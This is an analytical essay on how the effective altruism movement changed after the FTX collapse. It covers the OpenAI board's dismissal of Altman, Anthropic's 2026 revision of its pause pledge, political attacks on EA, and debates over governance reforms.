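A change of name is also different from a change of policy. An AI safety group could stop mentioning effective altruism and still have the same staff, funder and rules. Another could keep using the name but start checking its donors. The second group would have changed more, but outsiders would notice the first group's change much more easily.

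### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had made it hard to supervise the company, but they gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, said he regretted his part. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, with a mostly new board.

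Two of the four board members who removed Altman had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before joining the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of EV's UK charity. EA's connection with OpenAI went back to 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave the lab $30 million. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of that arrangement and stayed until 2021. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites the grant as an example of EA's influence on the industry. But Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist.

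Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had misled other directors to try to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. In 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

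If these accounts are right, the directors took complaints about a powerful man's honesty seriously and acted without waiting for proof of a crime, which the movement's leaders had failed to do with Bankman-Fried in 2018. Nobody has shown that Altman committed a crime, and the directors didn't need to believe he had, because a board can't do its job if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it.

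Others thought the directors had been reckless. The board gave Microsoft almost no warning and never explained its decision to the staff, who then had little reason to side with it. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the board members' "religion" of effective altruism for endangering the benefits of AI. *The New York Times* reported that when executives warned of the company's collapse, Toner answered that even this could be consistent with the board's mission. Her answer was roughly what OpenAI's charter required, since the nonprofit that controlled the company had a duty to humanity, not to investors, though it also sounds like the answer of someone prepared to sacrifice everything for one goal.

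The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its authority when it removed Altman, and that it had done so because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. But they found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, that the directors had rushed, and that he hadn't had a chance to answer their concerns.

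The evidence points more to a dispute about candor than to an attempt by effective altruists to stop AI. It also suggests that the directors judged Altman much better than they acted on that judgment. They may have had good grounds to distrust him, but they needed to convince employees and investors, and a single vague phrase wasn't enough to do that.

Altman's dismissal is poor evidence that the movement's new concern with integrity changed anything at OpenAI. McCauley had served on a board that FTX's collapse threw into crisis, but none of the directors has publicly connected the decision with FTX, and the complaints against Altman would have been serious even if FTX had not collapsed. The dismissal did give people in the technology industry a second reason to avoid the EA name.

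### Dropping the name

*Misanthropic Altruism*, a critical article in Compact, claims that many effective altruists renounced the name after Bankman-Fried's downfall but kept the ideas, and notes that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. Nobody seems to have counted how many people renounced the name. The grants do show that the work continued, as one would expect, since being embarrassed by FTX gives a researcher no reason to stop studying how AI systems fail.

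Avoiding the EA name can be prudent for a group that advises governments. A congressional aide may know nothing about EA except that Bankman-Fried belonged to it, and an AI safety researcher won't want to spend half of a ten-minute meeting with her discussing FTX. Many people in the field also never considered themselves effective altruists, so the name would be inaccurate for them.

Avoiding the name "effective altruism" gives organizations limited protection, however, because journalists can trace money and careers. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* attacked the Horizon Institute, which places technology experts in government. Its evidence included Horizon's funding and the past employment of two senior people at Horizon, who had worked at the same Georgetown think tank as Toner.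 It described the think tank's founder, Jason Matheny, as a "luminary" of the movement. A former job at an organization founded by someone admired in EA is a weak connection, but funding is a stronger one, and a group that influences policy should expect people to ask about its funding.

An organization's origins matter more when knowing them might have changed what its supporters did. Humans First campaigns for AI safety among conservatives. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* described the campaign's roots in EA and repeated a charge that the movement had hired Republican lobbyists to give it "cover." A conservative can sincerely support AI safety whoever suggested it to him, but if knowing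 who started the campaign would have stopped him from signing, the organizers should have told him.

Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves the most from the effective altruism label. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document describing how Anthropic's AI model Claude should behave, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization." Dario Amodei has also denied being a member.

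Anthropic doesn't count itself as an EA organization, and in some ways it clearly isn't one, since it sells AI to businesses and its investors expect a return. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization," partly because Dario Amodei was among the earliest effective altruists. That description fits how Anthropic began better than what it does now, but the company does have connections to EA. Scribner cites *TIME*'s finding of deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and AFP reports that Karnofsky was once Dario Amodei's roommate.

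In March 2025 an anonymous post on the movement's forum borrowed the OpenAI board's phrase and accused Anthropic of not being "consistently candid" about its ties to effective altruism. The charge has some force. Daniela Amodei's statement can be true, since only she can say which words she identifies with. But a journalist who asks the question probably wants to know who influenced the company, and her answer doesn't tell them. She could have said that she doesn't use the label, but that her husband helped found the movement and several early colleagues and investors belonged to it. That would have been somewhat awkward for her, but anyone who later looked up the history would have had less reason to feel misled.

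Neither of the Amodeis seems to have publicly called themselves an effective altruist, so it is more accurate to say that they declined the label than that they dropped it. Either way, we can't tell from a change in description whether Anthropic became more honest or more careful.

### How Karnofsky disclosed his ties

Karnofsky's own disclosures were fuller and began long before FTX failed. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

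Karnofsky repeated the main point in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. At the start of *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) disclosed that Karnofsky had conflicts of interest because his wife was president of Anthropic. They added that the interviewer also had a conflict because Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

Later in the conversation, Karnofsky reminded listeners that his marriage gave him a conflict of interest, just before arguing that a successful and careful AI company could do a lot of good. It could use its income to study the safety of the most advanced systems, which he called "a weird kind of earning to give," and it could influence regulation. He also warned that a company that mainly wanted to win could use up money and talent that might have gone to something better, and leave everyone less time to prepare.

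Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff early in 2025 and now helps run its safety policy. Disclosing his marriage is less useful in this role than it was when he was giving his opinion in an interview. Listeners who know about the marriage can discount what he says about AI companies, but knowing about it doesn't protect anyone from a badly designed safety policy. The public needs other people to check his work, which is one reason outside reviews of Anthropic matter.

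### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI systems into safety levels, loosely modeled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic pledged to pause if it became able to build more dangerous systems before it could put those safeguards in place. The next month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, defended such policies as "pauses done right."

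Anthropic's pledge was never absolute. Its board could amend the policy, and a later version allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival was already creating the same danger without them. Still, people outside the company reasonably took the pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't proceed safely.

Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its systems.

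Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests often couldn't clearly show whether a system had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that no single company could build some of the strongest protections alone. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would soon hold everyone to similar rules, but they mostly hadn't.

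Critics replied that none of this excuses dropping the pledge. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a pledge to pause was needed mainly to counter the temptation to keep up with them. A company that promises to stop only when it is well ahead is promising to stop only when doing so would hurt it least. Some employees presumably joined, and some officials presumably favored lighter regulation, partly because they trusted the earlier version.

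The disagreement depends on how likely a pause by Anthropic is to persuade its rivals to pause too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if every leading company continues, 11 percent if only Anthropic pauses, and 5 percent if they all pause. If Anthropic's decision has no effect on the others, it should continue. But if its pause has a probability p of persuading the rest to follow, the average risk from pausing is 11 − 6p percent, which is below 10 percent whenever p is more than 1 in 6. Anthropic's argument depends on the real probability being low, which it may well be, given how hard the companies are competing. But that probability also depends on whether rivals and governments believe that Anthropic keeps commitments that put it at a disadvantage, and they have less reason to believe it after February 2026.

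This was a test of promise-keeping, and the result is mixed. Anthropic announced the change openly, which is much better than quietly ignoring the old policy, and it hadn't publicly reached a point where the pledge would have required it to stop. But withdrawing a promise after collecting its benefits can be almost as bad as breaking it, as when the passenger in Parfit's example tells the driver at the edge of town that he has changed his mind about paying her.

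The company has kept other commitments. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain military purposes, and fell out with the Trump administration as a result. In September 2026, Dario Amodei published a long essay in favor of slowing AI development. This is consistent with the new policy, because he called for the whole industry to slow down together.

The rewrite was a real change of policy, but it had little to do with FTX. Anthropic's stated reasons concern competition, measurement and politics. The rewrite also went against the advice effective altruists had been giving one another since 2022, because it replaced a fairly firm rule with a judgment about consequences. Karnofsky, the policy's main author, had himself warned against maximizing, though he can answer that he never favored following rules however bad the results. But Yudkowsky's old warning about biased judges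 seems to fit the people making this judgment rather well, since they work for a company that would lose a great deal by pausing.

### 80,000 Hours and CEA choose differently

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would now concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It said that AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, might arrive within a few years, and that too few people were working on the dangers. It left its older material on other causes online, but its new articles, podcasts and advice would mostly be about AI.

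80,000 Hours attributed this substantial change to progress in AI. It doesn't look like moderation, because someone who wants to work on malaria will now find that 80,000 Hours focuses mostly on other problems. Manheim complained about this kind of narrowing in 2022. But an organization can specialize without claiming that everyone else should. A reader interested in malaria can go to GiveWell, and specializing may make an organization's career advice more useful than covering several fields badly.

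The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept a broader focus. In *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson wrote that the people who hired him had been open to other directions, but CEA had decided to stay a single organization rather than wind down, break up or change its name. It also decided to judge its programs by their effect on EA as a whole. Its "principles-first" approach leaves people to reach their own conclusions about AI, malaria or chicken welfare.

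When Zach Robinson first explained the principles-first approach, some readers asked whom the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was supposed to serve. One compared the movement's members to parishioners, whom a church must keep in mind even though it can't always please them. Another argued that CEA doesn't need to represent everyone who takes part, because its name refers to effective altruism and not to effective altruists.

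CEA chose to keep the name despite the drawbacks, which is some evidence against the idea that the whole movement tried to hide its identity. But "principles-first" describes an emphasis, and people can fairly ask how far it holds in practice when AI gets the most attention. When CEA appointed Robinson, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the AI company's directors. His role there could make people in the movement more hesitant to criticize Anthropic in front of him, though it doesn't show that he favored AI over other causes.

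### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." His post drew more than 100 million views, according to AFP, and Amodei's essay followed within days. The Trump administration, which wanted faster AI development, responded by attacking effective altruism.

The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous," and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex." *Behind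 the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy. ABC Color reported that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, arguing that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and the right to restrain everyone else.

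The following week, a memo circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo explain that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. He accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living," and possible machine minds over Americans. He named both Amodeis among the people who built the EA network, and called the family and professional ties around the company "the Anthropic knot."

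Parts of the memo describe real beliefs unkindly. Many effective altruists do think that a foreigner's life matters as much as a neighbor's, and some do worry about shrimp. But the memo lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without directly connecting them to Dario Amodei or tying them to Bankman-Fried, whom it also mentions. A reader would learn little from it about whether EA organizations had become more honest or better governed since 2022.

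Forlini suggests a more practical motive for attacking EA, which was to discredit worries about AI before Congress acted on them. If so, it hadn't worked by late September. A Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though most of them had probably never read anything by an effective altruist.

The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that effective altruism gives the very rich moral permission to pile up money and power, though it conceded that humbler effective altruists often fund worthy projects. An *Economist* leader, reprinted in the *Hindustan Times* as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, defended the movement against charges of fanaticism and praised its early predictions about AI, but argued that its moral calculations give too little weight to duties such as keeping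 promises. It added that effective altruists had helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably sped up AI by adding to the competition.

The criticism about promises is fairer as a criticism of the theory than of the written guidance, which had included advice to be honest and trustworthy since at least 2017. The point about competition is harder to answer, because the founders of both companies hoped that careful people would control a dangerous technology, but each new company gave the others a reason to hurry.

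Singer replied to the administration in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), he pointed to the $1.4 billion that GiveWell had directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He told AP, in *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, that it was "a complete mischaracterization" to treat EA as a campaign about AI safety, and that AI was one element but, in his view, not the main one. He is right about the movement's history and much of its money, although its AI work was what had brought it into conflict with the White House.

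### Whether to answer

In 2022, before MacAskill's book came out, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Open Philanthropy and the Forethought Foundation expected effective altruism to get more publicity and described their plans for handling it in *EA will likely get more attention soon*. That September, two months before FTX collapsed, CEA hired its first head of communications. According to *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA*, everyone had wanted the movement to have a good public image, but nobody had been in charge of it.

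The attacks on EA in 2026 reopened the question of how much the movement should say publicly. In a forum discussion, *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a politically conservative effective altruist called the attacks the worst public relations crisis in the movement's history. He thought its leaders were not paying attention while millions of people formed their first impression of EA from its enemies. He wanted members to correct the falsehoods politely on social media and to talk to conservative commentators who knew little about the movement and might change their minds.

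Several people disagreed. One thought replying to insults would make them seem more serious than they were, and another thought doing good was the best way to improve a reputation over time. A third cited visits to EA's Wikipedia page, which had risen less than during the OpenAI board crisis and much less than after FTX. Page visits are a useful measure of curiosity but a poor measure of hostility, since someone who has just read that EA is a cult may not feel any need to look it up.

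Another participant estimated that CEA had spent about 4 percent of its money on marketing and communications in 2025, or $800,000 to $900,000, while 80,000 Hours had been spending $2 million to $3 million a year on marketing. He thought CEA should raise its share to at least 10 percent and take most of the money from conferences, which mainly serve people already involved in EA. He reported that CEA had said it was short of suitable people to hire, not of money. Others suspected that CEA was looking too hard for committed effective altruists and should hire experienced press officers who knew a little about EA.

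CEA's media manager replied that her team took the situation seriously and invited the critic to write to her. By November Robinson was saying more in public, telling AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that CEA could explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to open up rather than retreat, and said that EA was "on an up," citing attendance at its October conference in New York. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good for the movement to have no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes went untold.

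This is a change from the winter of 2022, when EV's staff needed permission to write a forum post about FTX. The political attacks seem to have prompted the change more directly than any lesson from the scandal did. This kind of openness is also easier, because Robinson can explain why some people care about shrimp without consulting a lawyer or exposing CEA to a lawsuit.

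## Whether critics judged the changes sufficient

People who ask whether the reforms after FTX were sufficient may be asking whether they would prevent another fraud, or whether the movement now deserves the public's trust. They may instead want to know whether the reforms changed incentives, so that someone who hears a worrying story about a rich donor has more reason to repeat it than to keep quiet. A reform can help with one of these and not the others. The breakup of EV, for example, limits the damage from a lawsuit but would do little to stop a dishonest donor. A charity could have excellent financial controls and still not deserve trust if its leaders had never explained their mistakes.

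It is too early to judge the reforms by whether another fraud has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without reforms the movement had a 5 percent chance each year of discovering that a major donor was a fraud, and that the reforms, if they worked, halved that chance. The chance of four years without such a discovery would be about 81 percent if the reforms didn't work and 90 percent if they did. Someone who initially gave the reforms a 50 percent chance of working should be only about 53 percent confident in them after those four years.

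Most critics have therefore argued about incentives and trust. Many of them had also reached their verdicts before there were any reforms to judge.

### Sharing power over money and decisions

Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, criticized how the movement made decisions a year before FTX failed. Their 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk," was about the study of threats to humanity's survival, a field that effective altruists largely funded and staffed. They argued that people reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, and that a fair process should decide, because much of the world may not share Silicon Valley's idea of a good future.

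In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that some effective altruists had urged her and her co-author not to publish, for fear that donors would withdraw. About a dozen others wrote to her privately to thank her or to admit that they were afraid to speak up themselves. In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing that the movement should reward people for disagreeing with its leaders, encourage whistleblowers, report conflicts of interest, and let more people decide on grants. MacAskill told her that leaders held a variety of opinions, and by her account nobody adopted any of her suggestions.

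She blamed effective altruists for not building institutions in which people "could be wrong safely," rather than for misjudging Bankman-Fried. She didn't blame longtermism or utilitarianism for the collapse. She had met Bankman-Fried in 2018, when she was flown to Oxford to interview for Alameda. Halfway through a day of trial trading, she gave up on joining because of little more than a bad feeling, which a movement can't rely on everyone having.

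Cremer also described a draft scoring system, leaked to her from CEA in 2019, for rating conference attendees by how useful they might become. It gave high scores for working on AI or at an EA organization, and low ones for working on global poverty or climate change. Its creator told her that CEA had dropped it. A discarded draft is weak evidence of how CEA treated anyone, but it illustrates her concern that people who want jobs and grants will learn which opinions to hold.

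About ten effective altruists made a similar case in January 2023 in *Doing EA Better*, most of which they had written before FTX failed. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They argued that the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as telling a funder that it rates a program 12 percent too low, but that people could lose grants for "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic methods. The writers believed prominent funders were sincere in saying they wanted critics to speak freely, but saw few such critics getting money, and someone who offended one large funder had hardly any others to turn to.

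The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that EA donors supported, helped fund Cremer's doctorate, so critics were not always denied funding. But *Doing EA Better* reports that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper.

### What the movement adopted

Cremer listed her proposals, with comments from Kemp, in *EA Structural Reforms*. *Doing EA Better* borrowed many of them, added others and set deadlines for several, which makes it easier to see what happened to them.

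| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly adopted. EV gave staff more contacts and an anonymous way to reach its boards, but the movement has no known fund to pay whistleblowers' legal costs |
| Report conflicts of interest in detail | Partly adopted. EV's trustees and executives had to declare theirs every year, mostly in private |
| Vet donors and publish a list of unacceptable sources of money | Partly adopted. EV checked its larger donors and kept a list, but didn't publish it |
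| Halve organizations' reliance on EA funders within five years | No sign that organizations in general have done it. The deadline is January 2028 |
| Split up the largest funders within three years | Not adopted. Coefficient Giving is still one organization, though other donors can now join some of its funds |
| Make grant decisions collectively within five years, with experts and randomly chosen members | No large funder seems to have begun. The deadline is January 2028 |
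| Let members elect and recall leaders | Not adopted |
| Set up an independent foundation to investigate and criticize EA | Not adopted, as far as anyone has reported |

The movement mostly adopted measures that any well-run charity would accept, and did not take up the proposals that would have taken control away from donors and executives. Even the adopted measures may owe little to Cremer, because Effective Ventures also had to satisfy a regulator and a bankruptcy estate. She had warned that standard measures wouldn't be enough. Enron had thorough rules for reporting conflicts of interest, and people there got around them.

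The nearest thing to an official review of the larger ideas was a project by Wise, Gooen and Donald (*Project on organizational reforms in EA*, 2023). Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and cataloged a year of forum posts about reform. The three found few clear improvements to recommend. Thoughtful people often disagreed about whether an idea was promising or would do more harm than good. A wider range of funders seemed more clearly beneficial but was harder to bring about. Besides the advice for boards, *2023 project on reforms in EA* lists guidance for grantmakers on conflicts of interest and guidance on whistleblowing.

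The reform project took about two months of one person's time. Wise and colleagues considered the proposals fairly, but two months was too short to test any of them. They also published a list of further ideas, most of which nobody had yet taken up. The project's leaders regretted first calling it a "taskforce," which made it sound more official than it was. A reader of *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* doubted that the project could be impartial, because Wise also worked on CEA's community health team.

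The reform proposals were part of the problem. Jason (2023), in *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, complained that discussions of power and transparency were often too vague to be useful, and suggested raising a modest sum to pay for more developed plans. For example, electing leaders requires deciding who can vote, and EA has no membership list. A rich donor could also recruit voters, or stop giving if he lost the vote.

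### Would voters have done better?

*Doing EA Better* argues that larger and more varied groups make better decisions. This can be true. If five people judge a donor independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, which beats a single expert who is right 80 percent of the time. But if the donor's charm reduces each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right about 32 percent of the time, and asking more people will lower that further.

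Ordinary members may well have misjudged Bankman-Fried badly in early 2022. The writers themselves recall a comment that gave well-supported reasons to be wary of him. Readers heavily downvoted it, and its author eventually deleted it. The writers could answer that the forum gives some users' votes more weight than others', and that most members had never heard the complaints about Alameda. But if hearing those complaints would have changed members' votes, then letting people hear complaints would do more than voting to fix the problem.

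They also ask what members would have decided about the attempt to bring Bankman-Fried into Musk's purchase of Twitter, which could have used up money he had promised to charity. A vote would not have bound him, though. Members can control a donor's money only if he gives it to them first, so the writers want donors to put much of their wealth into trusts that EA organizations control. If Bankman-Fried had funded such a trust, FTX's creditors would probably have tried to recover the money.

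Cremer suggested a cheap experiment in which randomly chosen members would review the decisions of one existing grant committee. Funders would have a good reason to share power if the members noticed problems the committee had missed, and structural critics would have reason to reconsider if the members did no better. Critics can fairly fault funders for not trying this, whatever the result would have been.

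### Insiders who gave up

Oliver Habryka worked at CEA in its early years, wrote the software the movement's forum is based on, and was one of the forum's most active members. He no longer posts there and advises others not to. His best guess, stated on his profile, is that effective altruism at large is doing great harm, with "no leadership or accountability in-place to fix it." He still thinks many of its principles are important, but says the community often sabotages them.

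His complaint about accountability dates from the first days of the crisis in November 2022, when he urged people at CEA and other organizations to discuss publicly what had gone wrong instead of working out an agreed story in private. He thought they were confusing the legal risk to themselves with the risk to the movement. If effective altruists had played a part in one of the century's biggest frauds, he argued, they should be willing to spend a few hundred hours in legal proceedings to learn from it. He had also kept most of his own concerns about FTX private, which he called one of the worst mistakes of his career.

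Some of Habryka's other complaints are older than FTX. He said that in eight years he had seen about a dozen cases in which MacAskill traded the community's health or its intellectual honesty for popularity. He also thought that endorsing Bankman-Fried despite many warnings should have been enough to end MacAskill's role as a leader. Habryka later took back some details about CEA's early years, because he and MacAskill agreed that people MacAskill had hired had probably lied to them both. He didn't change his overall view.

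Since November 2022, EV has repaid the money, a regulator has examined its trustees, and everyone who was on its boards at the time has left. But the departures had various causes, and they don't show who ignored the warnings. MacAskill no longer sits on EV's board, but in 2025 he was still writing advice for a gathering of leaders of the movement's organizations. That is reasonable if he made an honest mistake about a man who fooled many others, but harder to defend if he had strong evidence and dismissed it.

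If the leaders gave an account, with dates, of what they heard and did, it could show which of these is closer to the truth and might vindicate some of them. Without one, someone like Habryka has little reason to assume the best, and neither he nor the leaders' defenders can settle the question from outside.

### Objections to the ideas themselves

The philosopher Leif Wenar (2024), writing in *Wired*, also focused on accountability, but he traced the problem back much further. He described philosophers who captured billionaires and were captured by them in return. He wrote that Bankman-Fried now faced the accountability that EA's founders "have always struggled to escape." *Effective Altruism Is Neither Effective Nor Altruistic* goes further, calling the lack of accountability "baked into EA" because the philosophy encourages people to treat rich financiers as geniuses. If that is right,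 a new board or a better conflict-of-interest policy can't do much.

Émile Torres calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and had come to roughly this view by about 2020, well before the collapse. Torres holds the movement responsible for Bankman-Fried because MacAskill encouraged him to earn to give, and accuses its leaders of preaching modesty while enjoying luxury. Torres's main example is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV bought as a conference venue, for $18.5 million by Torres's account. Torres now worries that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars more.

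The charge about earning to give fits the advice of 2014 better than the stricter advice that 80,000 Hours was giving by 2017. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss, because people who ask others to count the lives their money could save should expect questions about spending on a manor house. But an organization can answer that charge by spending less, without needing new ideas. The *Economist* leader that the *Hindustan Times* reprinted called talk of a cult "too crude," because effective altruists eagerly debate almost anything. Its own verdict was "admirable, but dangerous."

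In October 2026, The New Republic tried to explain how effective altruism's ideas themselves cause harm. Anyone who wants to do the most good with a fixed sum has to decide how much helping one group matters compared with helping another. The magazine says this predisposes effective altruists to defer to a chosen elite, justify concentrated wealth and power, and disregard people's well-being and agency.

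Its example is a program that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. The same money could save "as many as eight lives" if spent on mosquito nets, so a strict effective altruist might consider the program harmful. That figure assumes that nets cost $2 each and that every 600 nets save one life. At $5 each, the top of the magazine's price range, the money would save about three lives. The comparison is still uncomfortable, and a movement that called such a program immoral would deserve the criticism.

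But a government that divides its budget between hospitals and job programs makes the same choice, whether or not it calculates the tradeoff. The magazine accepts a similar point when it discusses cancer research. Counting every life equally would favor older patients, and counting years of life would favor children, but the magazine thinks either method would be better than the current market, which spends more on erectile dysfunction than on endometriosis.

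The link between calculation and deference is more plausible. Most people can't check an estimate of how much good a charity does, let alone of how much a project reduces the risk of extinction, so they trust whoever produced it. That can give a few people great influence. This is partly a problem of governance, which outside reviews and more funders could reduce, but those reforms wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to weigh one group's needs against another's at all.

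These objections also predate the reforms, and EV's hiring of more accountants gave critics who already rejected the ideas no reason to accept them. The philosopher Alice Crary published *Against 'Effective Altruism'* in 2021. The New Republic's *Effective Altruism Is Bunk, Crypto Is Bad for the Planet* appeared while FTX was collapsing in 2022, and criticized 80,000 Hours for ranking climate change seventh among the world's problems based on guesses about extinction.

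Different evidence could in principle change the critics' minds. It would matter whether people who reason as effective altruists do break promises or defer to the rich more often than equally ambitious people, but nobody seems to have studied this. It will be easier to observe how Anthropic's money is spent. Jacob Davis titled his November 2026 *Jacobin* article "Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself." He and Torres will have a much stronger case if most of the new money pays for conferences, recruitment and salaries within the movement than if most of it goes to poor people and to researchers with no ties to the movement.

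### Defenders of the principles

In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Dylan Matthews wanted "much stronger guardrails" to stop another Bankman-Fried, but thought it was no time to give up on a movement that had saved many lives. He disclosed that his section of Vox had been awarded $200,000 by Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that month in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*. He agreed with Matthews that the movement's immature culture was at fault, not earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism in themselves. But he thought Matthews then took the argument in a seriously mistaken direction.

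Defenders usually add, as MacAskill did in November 2022, that Bankman-Fried broke norms the movement had already published. On this view, the reforms only need to make effective altruists harder to fool and quicker to enforce their own rules. This is a fairly good reply to someone who says the movement's written principles approved of fraud, but it doesn't answer Cremer, who never said that. Even if the fraud doesn't discredit those principles, it still raises the question of who was responsible for oversight.

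Evidence that the ideas affected how other people behaved would weaken the defenders' case. If an email showed that a leader had knowingly overlooked Bankman-Fried's dishonesty because of the good his money could do, it would be much harder to blame Bankman-Fried alone. A second large fraud by someone who justified it in the same way would also damage their case.

Some defenders ask critics what they would do instead. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) replies to this challenge from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that critics don't need to offer an alternative if the movement makes the world worse. The post accepts that GiveWell does more good than harm but, in what it calls an "uncalculated opinion," doubts that the same is true of a movement that committed to earning to give and longtermism and "went all in on SBF."

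That split verdict is more useful than a single grade for all of EA, because a donor can trust GiveWell's research on malaria without trusting the people who vouched for Bankman-Fried. It would be hard to calculate, though. Although GiveWell publishes estimates of lives saved, people who study AI safety disagree about whether the movement has made AI safer or mainly helped companies build it sooner.

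### Too worried about its image

Others think the movement learned the wrong lesson and became timid. MacAskill makes a similar argument in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025). After FTX, he writes, the core of the movement adopted a "PR mentality," asking what would be good for EA's brand when it should have asked which ideas were true, important and overlooked. He thinks this has failed even as public relations, and that it is "corrosive to EA's soul" because people who stop trying to work out what is true will choose the wrong problems.

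He acknowledges that the first months were extremely difficult and doesn't claim to know what the right decisions were then, but he objects that the habit lasted. He found the movement "intellectually adrift" and its forum underwhelming, and he saw many of its best thinkers already treating it as a thing of the past. He wants it to take on neglected questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power.

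MacAskill's criticism is narrower than a general charge of overcorrection. He objects to how effective altruists talk in public, and someone could fully agree with him while keeping EV's donor checks, spending rules and declarations of interest. His view is surprisingly close to what Habryka said in November 2022, when he blamed "dumb PR games" for helping to cause the disaster. The two disagree sharply about MacAskill's own record, but both think the movement was too concerned with how it looked. Habryka saw that concern as predating the FTX disaster, while MacAskill describes it mainly as a reaction to it.

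MacAskill's evidence for the damage is mostly his own impression, and he mentions another possible cause himself. AI safety has become a field with its own institutions, and on many campuses AI safety groups are displacing EA groups. People who once argued on the forum may have left to work on AI safety. EV had also lifted most of its speech restrictions a year before he wrote, so either people stayed cautious out of habit or caution was never the main reason the discussion had faded.

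He also argues that effective altruists will be controversial whatever they do, so a little more controversy harms them less than it used to. The White House's attacks in 2026 support the first claim, since years of careful messaging hadn't prevented them. The second claim is true of unpopular arguments but doubtful for conduct. When Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, other organizations worried that they would suffer for it, and a movement with a damaged reputation may have less goodwill to spare.

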